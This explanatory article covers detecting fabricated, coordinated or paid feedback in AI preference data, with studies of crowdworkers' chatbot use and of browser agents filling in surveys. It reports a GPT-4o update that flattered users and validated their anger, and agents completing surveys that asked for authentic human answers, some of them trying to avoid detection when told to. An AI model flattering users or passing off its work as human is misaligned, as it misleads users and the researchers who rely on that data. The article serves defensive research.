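# Detecting fabricated or paid human feedback in preference data for AI training

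## Preference data and the ways feedback can be fabricated

Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs a person judged better, or of the scores a person gave them. Companies that build language models (programs that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT) use these records to train their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to rank finished models against each other. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that comparisons are collected because nobody can write down a formula for what makes an answer good, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better and find this much easier than writing a good one.

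Training on preference data assumes that a person made each judgment independently. But an annotator (a person hired to give preference labels, scores or written reasons) may hand the work to a language model, one party may vote from many accounts, or a company may buy votes for its own product. The resulting records are fabricated feedback when someone presents them as independent human judgment. Detecting it means inferring how a record was produced from traces such as writing style, working speed, score patterns or agreement with other annotators.

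### From one comparison to a reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the chip maker Nvidia collected a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Nvidia is the requester, meaning whoever collects the feedback. It takes a prompt that a real user once typed into a chatbot and has two different language models respond to it. Three to five annotators then read both responses independently. Each gives a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and writes a justification of 10 to 50 words, called the rationale. The scale has no zero, but an annotator can declare that neither response is valid, and one such verdict removes the comparison. Of the remaining scores, Nvidia keeps the three that agree most. It drops the comparison if those differ by more than two points and otherwise rounds their average.

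Much of this detail disappears before training. Common practice, according to Lambert, reduces the graded score to a bare label, one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

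P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

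Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. Suppose the model scores A one point higher than B. The penalty is 0.31 if A is the recorded winner and 1.31 if B is, and the correction to the scores is about 2.7 times as large when B is the winner. A label that contradicts what the model has learned so far therefore changes the scores more than one that confirms it. The language model is trained next. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely.

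Neither the formula nor the penalty has a term for the annotator, so a label that an engineer reached after ten minutes of testing code is treated the same as one that a chatbot produced in two seconds.

### Where the judgments come from

Large requesters mostly hire annotators through vendors. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the vendors Scale AI and Translated supplied more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, in which batches arrive weekly for six weeks and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Hired work leaves the most detailed record, which includes a label, often a strength of preference and a rationale, and an annotator's history across many tasks. A requester that runs its own annotation page can also log how long each task took and what the annotator typed or pasted, while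 one that buys finished batches sees only what the vendor passes on. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that one from a language model costs under a cent, so an annotator who is paid per task and secretly uses a chatbot keeps most of the difference.

Public voting sites collect judgments from volunteers. On Chatbot Arena (now simply Arena), the best known of them, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of 1.8 million of these votes. Each entry holds the two models, the vote, a timestamp, the prompt's language, the lengths of the prompt and answers, and a scrambled voter identifier that the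 site's operators derived from the network address. The log contains no prompts, answers or rationales. The identifier also doesn't reliably distinguish individual voters, because a whole office may share one address and one person can use dozens. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Arena turns the votes into ratings with Bradley-Terry or with Online Elo, a method that updates ratings after each contest. The formula is the one above, with one score per model instead of one per response.

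The remaining preference data comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons inside products. A click rates a single response, so it yields no comparison, but developers can still train on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that used these clicks as an additional reward signal. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks one of these buttons in Claude, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the user's ID from the feedback before using it. This protects privacy, but anyone who has only the records without IDs cannot tell whether five hundred clicks came from one account, so that check has to happen before the IDs are removed.

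### What counts as fabrication

Machine-generated feedback is a label, score or rationale that a language model produced and a person submitted as their own. For example, an annotator on HelpSteer3-Preference, which allows web search but prohibits language-model tools, could paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its verdict and two-sentence explanation. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers about annotation projects for *Data Annotation as Measurement*, and two brought up the difficulty of keeping crowdworkers from using language models. Studies of live work are needed to measure how often this happens.

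Coordinated feedback consists of votes or ratings from many accounts that appear independent but follow one party's plan. In chatbot voting, for example, someone who can recognize a model by how it answers could direct fifty accounts to vote for it whenever it appears. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) uses the term "adversarial" for votes that aim to inflate a target model's ranking.

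Paid feedback is feedback bought by a party with a stake in the result. Suppose a start-up about to raise money offers strangers two dollars each to visit a voting site and favor its model. The voters are real people and may read the answers, but they are paid to choose a particular winner. An annotator's ordinary wage does not count, because the requester pays it whichever response wins. The categories differ in what is false about the feedback, which can be who judged, how many people judged independently, or whether the judge was free to choose. They overlap in practice because a purchased campaign usually follows a plan, and the people hired for it may use a chatbot to write their reasons.

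A good deal of bad or odd feedback is none of these. Harvey and colleagues, who also reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, trace annotation problems to five sources:

- error, where the annotator did not follow the instructions;
- ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer;
- impossibility, where the item itself does not contain enough information;
- subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs;
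- identity, where the wrong kind of annotator gave the answer, whatever its content.

Their example of an identity problem is an AI-generated annotation in a task meant to elicit human preferences. Better instructions resolve ambiguity and retraining helps with error, but neither helps when the annotator is not doing the judging. Coordinated votes fit the scheme less neatly, since each may come from the right kind of person and the only deception is presenting the votes as independent.

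Careless feedback is easy to confuse with fabricated feedback because both can be fast, shallow and repetitive. Volunteers on voting sites have little incentive to take care, and *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* distinguishes their "apathetic" votes from adversarial ones and from "arbitrary" votes between answers that hardly differ. Disagreement is not suspicious in itself either. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, with peaks near −2 and 2, while Translated's annotators clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which went to Translated, were easier. A detector tuned on one vendor's honest annotators could easily flag the other's as anomalous.

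Openly declared AI feedback is not fabricated either. Some public datasets name GPT-4 as their annotator. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combines human and machine labeling, lets its annotators consult search engines and many language models while they verify preferences. Because some projects allow annotators to ask a chatbot which answer is better and others forbid it, identifying a breach requires knowing the project's rules as well as seeing the text or label.

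### Why a fabricated label can be accurate

Requesters usually check label quality by comparing annotators with each other or with expert answers. Fabricated labels are often good enough to pass these checks.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained language models with preferences from people and, separately, with preferences from another language model, then had human evaluators judge the results. Evaluators preferred the AI-trained model to one trained without preferences 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, versus 73% and 64% for the human-trained model. When the two were compared directly, they were statistically even. The AI-trained model did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its responses rated harmless against 76% for the human-trained model. The models are old by now and the tasks were narrow, but the AI-generated preferences clearly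 contained information useful for training.

Filters that keep the annotations that agree most, like the one used for HelpSteer3-Preference, can favor annotators who secretly use language models. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, compared labels on 300 prompts. People agreed with each other a little under 80% of the time and with language models about 80% of the time (90.33% in one case), while language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. If two of five annotators secretly use language models, their labels will tend to match, and the label the filter drops is more likely to come from an honest person with a minority view.

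Machine ratings are harder to tell from human ratings on some tasks than on others. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaced some human ratings with a language model's and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The substitution hardly changed alpha for film ratings but lowered it for fact-checking ratings. Unusually high agreement may therefore reveal machine ratings on one task and unusually low agreement on another, while perhaps nothing will reveal them on a third.

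Why object to an accurate label, then? Partly because the requester paid for something else, often a hundred times over. Beyond the money, errors from different sources behave differently. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. A person's slips tend to wash out over thousands of comparisons. A language model's habits, such as a preference for its own style of answer, repeat in the same direction each time, and a requester who believes the data to be human has no reason to correct for them. (What this does to a trained model is an experimental question.)

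Genuine feedback can mislead too. The GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up data made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company thought the clicks had probably contributed, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone had fabricated them. Evidence that a label is genuine is only weak evidence that it is good, and vice versa.

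### Measuring a detector

A detector is a rule or classifier that scores how likely an item, annotator or account is to be fabricated. Its user sets a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of fabricated cases that are flagged. The false positive rate is the share of genuine cases that are flagged by mistake. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random fabricated case above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. It is less useful for deciding whether to accuse someone, because a detector with a good AUROC may still miss most fabricators when the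 false positive rate is kept low enough for the requester to accept.

A detector's precision depends heavily on how common fabrication is, even though its true and false positive rates do not. If a detector catches 80% of fabricators and wrongly flags 5% of honest annotators, then the fewer fabricators there are among 1,000 annotators, the larger the share of flagged annotators who are honest.

| | 100 fabricators | 20 fabricators |
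|---|---|---|
| Fabricators flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Honest annotators flagged | 45 | 49 |
| All flags | 125 | 65 |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

Both columns use the same detector. With 20 fabricators, three of every four people it flags are innocent, so a requester who withholds pay because of a flag mostly punishes honest work. Restoring precision to 64% at that prevalence (the share of cases that are fabricated) would require cutting the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

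A requester rarely knows the prevalence of fabrication in advance, but can estimate it from the total number of flags if both error rates are right. For example, 65 flags in 1,000 is a rate of 6.5%. An entirely honest workforce would produce a rate of 5%, and dividing the remaining 1.5 points by the 75-point gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate gives an estimated prevalence of 2%. But if the false positive rate for this workforce were really 6.5%, the same 65 flags would be consistent with no fabricators.

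Readers need these definitions to interpret published figures. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the voting site's methods, reports testing a detector for anomalous users on 25 hand-picked anomalous users and 25 normal ones, with results of 90% "true positive" and 60–70% "true negative". At the stricter of its two settings, the detector flagged 14 users, 13 of them anomalous, which is a precision of 93%. The true positive rate in the usual sense is 13 out of 25, or 52%, and the false positive rate is one out of 25, or 4%. In a population where 2% of users are anomalous, those rates would give a precision of about 21%, though this estimate is very uncertain because the false positive rate is based on a single false alarm.

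The meaning of an error rate also depends on the unit of detection. A detector can judge a single item (one label or one rationale), an annotator's whole body of work, an account, or a group of accounts that may be acting together. Suppose an item-level detector wrongly flags 5% of honest rationales, and an honest annotator submits 50. If the mistakes are independent, that person has a 92% chance of at least one flag, so a rule that dismisses people after one flag would dismiss nearly everyone. It is better to pool the results for each annotator. An honest annotator can expect two or three flags in 50 rationales, while someone who fabricates everything can expect about 40 if the detector catches 80% of fabrications. But pooling also relies on the mistakes being independent. If a person's natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector will flag them repeatedly, and pooling will make a small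 bias look like strong evidence of fabrication. Group detection doesn't require any single account to look strange. If twenty accounts each cast ten plausible votes, what they have in common may be the only sign that they are acting together.

### When the data change

Each of these rates comes from a particular test set. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build or tune a detector and the data it is applied to.

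A detector trained on one model's output may miss text from other models, including later releases. The annotators on *Skywork-Reward-V2* could choose among models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. A new task or domain can change both the false positive and false negative rates, as the contrast between film ratings and fact-checking suggests. A new population of writers or raters mainly risks raising the false positive rate, because it changes what honest work looks like. In HelpSteer3, honest work looked different even between the project's two vendors.

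Honest people's judgments also change over time. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" verdicts averaged 17.1% over the whole sample and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose within the same voter identifiers, by 1.90 points a month, and their checks on prompts and on changes to the site did not explain the rise. Among votes that picked a winner, the results barely changed. A detector that compared a 2024 voter's harshness with 2023 norms would therefore flag the voter as anomalous when standards had simply risen.

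A change in prevalence doesn't affect the true and false positive rates, but it can sharply reduce precision, as in the table above. Deliberate adaptation differs from all of these changes because annotators are acting to avoid detection. They retype chatbot text once they learn that the requester checks for pasting, and ask the chatbot to write casually if they learn that the requester checks phrasing. Error rates measured before annotators knew about the checks are a poor guide to the rates afterward.

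### How studies know the truth

To compute any of these accuracy figures, a researcher has to know which cases are fabricated. The data alone doesn't show this, so each study has to establish ground truth through its design, which limits what researchers can conclude from its accuracy figure.

In a simulation, researchers generate bad feedback by following a rule. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* took 55,000 preferences from Arena, assumed that they reflect the true ranking of the models, and studied how poor votes would affect that ranking. In a simulation, researchers know exactly which feedback they fabricated and can vary its share. But real attackers may not behave according to the rule, and the original votes may already include bad ones.

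Researchers also generate fabricated feedback by having a language model write labels or rationales, which they compare with human ones. They know exactly which items the model wrote, but they know less about whether their prompts resemble what an annotator in a hurry would type, or how much an annotator would edit the output. They often take it on trust that the other items came from humans. If 10% of the supposedly human rationales came from a chatbot, a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 10%.

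Researchers can also buy fabricated feedback, which gives them samples of what is actually sold, including its quirks. But sellers willing to deal with a stranger may do cruder work than those who serve regular clients. Researchers also learn nothing from the purchase about the surrounding accounts, some of which may belong to the seller's other customers.

Hand-picking test cases, as *Chatbot Arena* did, favors blatant ones. The anomalous users in its test had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, and the users the detector missed behaved oddly only some of the time.

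Self-report means asking annotators whether they used a language model, usually with a promise that they won't be penalized for their answer. It is the only one of these designs that covers ordinary work by people who were not playing an assigned role. Some who used a model will deny it anyway, and others will not count having a chatbot polish their wording. A true positive rate computed on those who admit it may not hold for those who hide it, who may well also try hardest to avoid detection.

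## Studies of live crowd work: keystrokes, timing and self-report

To learn how often paid workers secretly use language models, researchers have to observe ordinary work. They post a paid task, let people do it however they like, and then try to determine who used a chatbot. They have no confirmed record of who did, so they compare several imperfect kinds of evidence: the text itself, a log of browser activity, and what the workers say when asked. Most of these studies collected written answers, which leave many more traces than a preference label does.

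### A first estimate from Mechanical Turk

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) give an early estimate of chatbot use among crowd workers. Around June 1, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, they posted a summarization task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers were paid one dollar to condense a medical paper's abstract from about 400 words to about 100. Because this is tedious to do by hand but easy for a chatbot, workers had more reason to use one than they would on most jobs. Forty-four workers submitted 46 distinct summaries.

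A script on the page logged every keystroke, copy and paste. The researchers also trained a text classifier for this one task, because GPTZero, a commercial detector, had recognized only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. Most of the human-written training examples came from crowdworkers in a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. The machine-written examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced when given the task's instructions. The classifier labeled 99% of test summaries correctly, or 97% when the abstract had not appeared in its training data.

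The published estimate of 33 to 46% comes from running this classifier on the 46 new summaries at two thresholds. The classifier rated 21 of them (46%) more than 50% likely to be synthetic. With a 98% threshold, the count falls to 15 (33%). This range reflects only the choice of threshold. The uncertainty from sampling is larger, with 95% confidence intervals of 31% to 61% for the looser threshold and 20% to 45% for the stricter one.

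The researchers left the keystroke log out of both counts and used it afterward to check the classifier, which used only the text. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labeled all five human. The other 41 involved some pasting, but many workers had just pasted passages from the abstract and rearranged them. To separate these cases, the researchers measured the longest stretch of text each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 pasted summaries, this stretch was under 10% of the abstract's length, so the pasted text had probably come from somewhere else. The classifier labeled ten of those 13 synthetic at the stricter threshold.

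The agreement between text and keystrokes is good evidence that many workers used ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence about the classifier's false positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still label five in a row correctly about one time in twenty.

### Asking people not to, and making it harder

The same group soon repeated the study with more workers on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), 168 workers first did the summarization task with no instructions about language models. Three methods of estimating prevalence from classifier scores put language model use at between 33% and 35%. The log again supported the classifier, which flagged 55% of summaries whose writers had copied text on the page and 9% of the others.

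The researchers then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions. Some workers got an indirect request to summarize "in your own words". Others got a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT, with a warning that they would be monitored. Independently of this, some saw the abstract as an image, and others could not copy and paste. The classifier's estimates of language-model use were as follows.

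| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each cell has about 80 people and a margin of error of roughly four to seven points, so small differences between neighboring cells mean little. The indirect request had no measurable effect. The direct request combined with either hurdle cut estimated use by almost half, to about one worker in six.

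The share of workers who reported using AI fell much more than the classifier's estimate did. With no request and no hurdle, 15.8% said they had used an AI tool, while the classifier's estimate was 27.6%. Under the direct request alone, 3.0% said so, while the estimate was 24.0%. The classifier's margins are too wide to rule out a real fall in use, but a likely explanation is that the request reduced people's willingness to admit using AI more than it reduced their use.

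Disabling pasting also removed one sign of ChatGPT use. The group had two strict rules meant to catch only clear cases. One flagged anyone who finished faster than a person reading 400 words a minute and typing 80. The other looked for extra blank lines that ChatGPT's web page added when a user selected an answer in a certain way. Together the rules caught 10.9% of workers in the unrestricted condition and none under the direct request with pasting disabled. Part of that drop is automatic, because the second rule can't be triggered when pasting is disabled.

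The researchers had marked the essential keywords in each abstract. Summaries classified as synthetic kept 40.1% of them, against 31.2% for those classified as human, so a requester who rewards annotators for quality alone could end up rewarding the ones who use a chatbot. The synthetic summaries were also much more similar to one another. Among summaries classified as human, the direct request lowered keyword retention by 6.2%, while the hurdles had no significant effect. Some workers in the other conditions may have had light help that the classifier missed, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

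Two years later, the same measures gave a worse result on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 participants in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Their detection rules, which rely on pasting and self-report, flagged 83.7% of Mechanical Turk workers in the ordinary version of the survey. When they disabled copying and pasting for a separate group of 51, they estimated from other traces that at least 27.5% had used a language model. Use probably fell, but 29.4% of the group gave unrelated answers or answers such as a bare "yes" to an open question. Keystroke data was missing for 13.7%, which suggests that those workers had tampered with the script. On Prolific, the number of flagged participants fell from four in 50 to none when participants were asked to avoid AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

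### What people admit

The most widely quoted self-report figure comes from *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), in which 34% of participants reported using language models to help them answer open-ended questions. The study surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, an online research platform, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article for Stanford's business school. The researchers promised participants that admitting use would not affect their eligibility for later studies. About two-thirds said they never used such tools on surveys, a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did so very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

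This 34% and the 33 to 35% found in the summarization study on the same platform measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. The 34% is the share of people who had used a language model on any survey. Most of them did so only sometimes, so the share of answers written with one should be lower. The summarization figure is the share of people who used one on a single, unusually tempting task.

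Many workers whom researchers suspect of using a language model, based on other evidence, deny it. In the prevention experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers afterward and promised to pay them whatever they said. Of the 31 workers whom the strict rules had caught, 11 admitted using a language model. In the drone survey, all 150 Prolific participants denied it, including the five whom the pasting rules flagged. On Mechanical Turk, 19 of 49 workers in the ordinary version said yes, and the pasting rules had flagged 17 of them. The percentages that Xu and Malkin report imply that the rules flagged 39 workers there, so fewer than half of those flagged admitted it. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of the people who said yes were clicking at random, so an admission is a good reason to discard an answer but does not quite prove how someone produced it.

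The difference between the platforms matters more than any single figure because it affects a detector's precision. The same survey with the same entry requirements flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, where 40.8% also came from closely related network addresses. If those were the rates of fabrication, a detector that catches 80% of fabricators and wrongly flags 5% of honest workers would have a precision of about 58% on Prolific and 99% on Mechanical Turk.

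### What researchers notice and what they do about it

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, mostly specialists in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed language-model use. Those with more than five years of experience noticed it more often, which suggests that others miss it. Participation was voluntary, so people who worry about the problem are probably overrepresented. (Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in this survey.)

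The most common signs were a writing style that seemed machine-made and suspiciously fast completion, each named by 28 of the 44. Fewer mentioned generic fluency, leftover formatting marks, or answers that resembled those of other workers. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool. Only five had tried automated detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues consider decisions based on these detectors to be as unreliable as subjective judgments, because a researcher who doesn't know which model a worker used may be unable to confirm that a flagged answer wasn't written by a human.

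The researchers acted on this evidence anyway. Twenty-five removed the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label, and six included them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment. Thirteen took no action against anyone. Some workers lost money or access to future jobs because of a sign whose false positive rate nobody had measured, which is a reason to ask how well each behavioral sign separates chatbot users from honest workers.

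### Pasting and leaving the window

Pasting is the most informative behavior in these studies, but a single copy or paste is weak evidence of chatbot use, since 30.7% of responses in the drone survey involved at least one. Xu and Malkin therefore built two rules. The first flags a participant who copies text from the survey and also pastes at least ten words from outside it. The second flags anyone who pastes at least once per open-ended question, which should catch people who give the chatbot a screenshot and so never copy anything. Pasted text can also include stray words from its source. One participant pasted an answer that still contained "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from ChatGPT's web page, and deleted those words before submitting.

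These rules can flag an honest person who looks up an unfamiliar term and drafts the answer in a separate editor, and they can miss a chatbot user who retypes the output or uses a browser extension that writes directly into the form. Nobody knows how common either error is, because the drone survey had no ground truth. Xu and Malkin had tried to obtain some in a pilot by randomly assigning 88 students to use a language model or not, but the students behaved unlike online workers. They didn't wander off to other websites, and some pasted in several paragraphs without shortening them. The pilot gave the researchers ideas for questions but no error rates they could apply to paid workers.

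Leaving the window is a weaker signal. A page can record when it loses focus, which normally happens when someone switches to a chatbot in another tab. In the drone survey, one test flagged everyone who left the window at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. It agreed with the core rules (pasting plus self-report) for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 76.9%, because the core rules flagged only 46 of the 199 participants. The test's F1 score was only 0.545. People also leave a page to answer a message or check a fact, and projects such as HelpSteer3-Preference allow web searches. The test also misses annotators who consult a chatbot on a phone, since they don't have to leave the window.

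### Response time and typing rhythm

Suspected chatbot users in the drone survey were not faster than other respondents, although researchers often treat speed as a sign of chatbot use. Their median time was 606 seconds, against 372 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. The figures for each group imply that 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so the comparison was largely between two platforms. Mechanical Turk workers may be slower for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as having several jobs open at once. The difference in platforms also confounds the other comparisons between the two groups.

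A minimum possible completion time is still useful. Under the strict rule from the Prolific study, reading a 400-word abstract and typing a 100-word summary takes at least about 135 seconds. Anyone who finishes faster did not read and type the whole thing, but they may have carelessly skipped the reading or pasted sentences from the abstract rather than used a chatbot. Times above the minimum provide little evidence, because experts and quick readers finish early and people who are interrupted finish late.

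Typing rhythm means the intervals between keystrokes and how long each key stays down. People usually pause and delete text as they compose, so a long answer typed at a steady pace without corrections could be copied from a chatbot, or equally from the worker's own notes. Dictation software and predictive keyboards also distort the record because they insert whole words or phrases at once. Xu and Malkin found nothing suspicious in their keystroke timings and suggested counting backspaces in future work. They also doubted that anyone would retype a chatbot's answer, since it saves no time over writing one's own. That reasoning fits surveys better than preference annotation. When the rationale is two sentences long and the two responses run to several pages, an annotator who has a chatbot read them saves a great deal of time, even if they type every word of the rationale.

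### Pointer movement and genuine comparison

Suspects in the drone survey averaged 71.8 clicks and everyone else averaged 69.1, so counting clicks doesn't help identify them. The pointer's path is more informative, especially if the page requires people to use the pointer to read.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, built such a page and used it to create PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 preference comparisons with three annotators each. All the text starts out blurred, and the annotator reveals it a little at a time by moving the mouse across it. The software turns these movements into a record of which words the person dwelt on and in what order they visited the prompt and the two responses. The 300 participants, recruited through Prolific, each judged ten pairs, with about 356 words in a typical item.

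Annotators re-read some part of the text in 54% of judgments. They went back most often to the response they eventually chose (38.4% of judgments, against 25.4% for the one they rejected). When they re-read anything, they usually finished with the chosen response, perhaps as a final check. The recorded reading covered 55% of the words in the responses, a figure that leaves out words the pointer crossed too quickly to count. Annotators skipped more toward the end of a response, especially one they were about to reject.

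Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed tended to read more slowly and switch more often between the two responses. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, as one would expect from a task that leaves so much room for taste.

de Langis and colleagues did not build PreferRead as a detector of fabricated feedback, and it contains no known machine-made judgments against which to test one. It is more useful as a warning against naive rules. A requester who assumed that genuine comparison includes re-reading would flag 46% of these judgments, and a rule that required both responses to be read to the end would also flag many of them. The researchers do suggest treating abnormally fast reading as possible low quality, and they dropped the 1.9% of trials in which people had uncovered less than a tenth of the words. But a low-quality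 judgment may simply come from a bored person.

In a pilot, some participants complained that the blurred page slowed them down. But on an ordinary page, where all the text is visible, a person can read both responses without moving the mouse, so a motionless pointer is very weak evidence that they didn't read them.

### Browser agents

A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser by itself, reading pages, filling in forms and clicking. An annotator who uses one doesn't have to copy or paste anything. Xu and Malkin believe that none of their participants used an agent in the summer of 2025. In February 2026, they tested three commercial agents on their survey, running each one 90 times.

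Google's Gemini agent refused every time, citing the consent form's call for authentic human responses. Anthropic's Claude finished 35 surveys and Perplexity's agent finished 28. When asked whether an AI had helped, these two agents answered yes in 61 of the 63 completed surveys, while humans suspected of using AI admitted it far less often. The agents completed fewer surveys when told to avoid detection. An annotator could still write a better prompt or answer that one question personally, so the high rate of admission can't be relied on.

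The two agents also left different technical traces. Perplexity's agent entered text through paste events, which the existing rules could catch, and it got stuck when the page disabled pasting. Claude's text appeared in the form without paste events or ordinary keyboard events, although the page still recorded mouse movement, and that combination is itself a sign of an agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six agents and found that Skyvern, an open-source agent, also filled in fields without keystrokes. Most of the six relied on the keyboard and hardly moved the mouse, while Skyvern moved it in a more human-like way.

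*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) is the largest of these tests to compare agents directly with people. The researchers built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped, and replied in a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made 546 visits in total. The researchers recorded technical details of each browser and 50 measures of typing, scrolling and mouse behavior. Browser details were of limited use because several agents can share the same browser, but behavior distinguished agents from people and from one another. Some agents jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page, while others scrolled in instantaneous leaps or repeatedly deleted and retyped text. In a case study, the researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while bot detection from the web security company Cloudflare detected only one.

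This is encouraging for a requester facing today's agents at their default settings. It is less clear how well the classifier would work on a hostile annotator. The students are a narrow sample of honest users, and each made about ten visits. If the random split into training and test data ignored who made each visit, most of the test participants would also have appeared in the training data. The authors expect that future agents may behave more like humans.

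*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) has a similar problem with its human baseline. It reports detecting 100% of its agent sessions when sorting visitors into humans, scripted bots and agents, but its human sessions come from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People move the mouse constantly while dragging a puzzle piece, so a detector trained on these sessions could misclassify annotators as machines because they move the mouse less while reading two long answers.

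Missing events are another unreliable cue. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared automated and human visits to an experimental shopping site. Event recording was unexpectedly incomplete for five of 72 human visits, so a rule that treated any gap as evidence of automation would have flagged 7% of the human visits. The study also included a bot that issued mouse and keyboard events through the computer's operating system. Such a bot produces the keyboard events that were absent in the Claude runs, so a detector can use only the timing and shape of the movements.

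### When the answer is a single click

An annotator who only has to choose between two responses can photograph the screen, use a chatbot on their phone to decide which response is better, and click that one. The page then records no pasting, typing or switching away from the window. Of the signals above, only time and pointer movement remain, and a real person using the page produces both.

A minimum completion time also gives less protection. Without any typing, the 135-second minimum for the summarization task falls to the time needed for reading, about 53 seconds for a typical PreferRead item at 400 words a minute. Even that minimum is too strict, because honest annotators skip the ends of responses and can sometimes reject a bad one after reading a sentence. Annotators who use a chatbot can also pass the time check by waiting before they submit.

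Asking for a rationale brings back some of the text signals, but they may indicate only who wrote the rationale, not who chose the label. The drone survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly in the researchers' tests. Only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin think that some people had a chatbot write the open answers but answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, carelessly. Platform differences may explain part of the gap. In preference work, such a person would submit a machine-written rationale for a careless human label. An annotator could just as easily take the label from a chatbot and type a dozen words of their own to justify it.

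Prolific offers requesters authenticity checks for language-model use, but these apply to free-text questions and can't be used when workers answer only by clicking. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest restricting some studies to phones, where switching between apps is less convenient. Doing so would lose most pointer data, because phones don't record finger movements between taps.

An annotator's own history may be more informative than any fixed threshold. If someone who has spent 90 seconds on each comparison for a month suddenly takes 20, or starts taking the same time over short and long items, a requester has reason to look more closely. Such a baseline is attractive because people differ in stable ways. In PreferRead, some annotators re-read much more often than others, though ten comparisons per person are too few to show whether a change in habits would stand out. Tiredness, practice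 or an easier batch can also cause a change.

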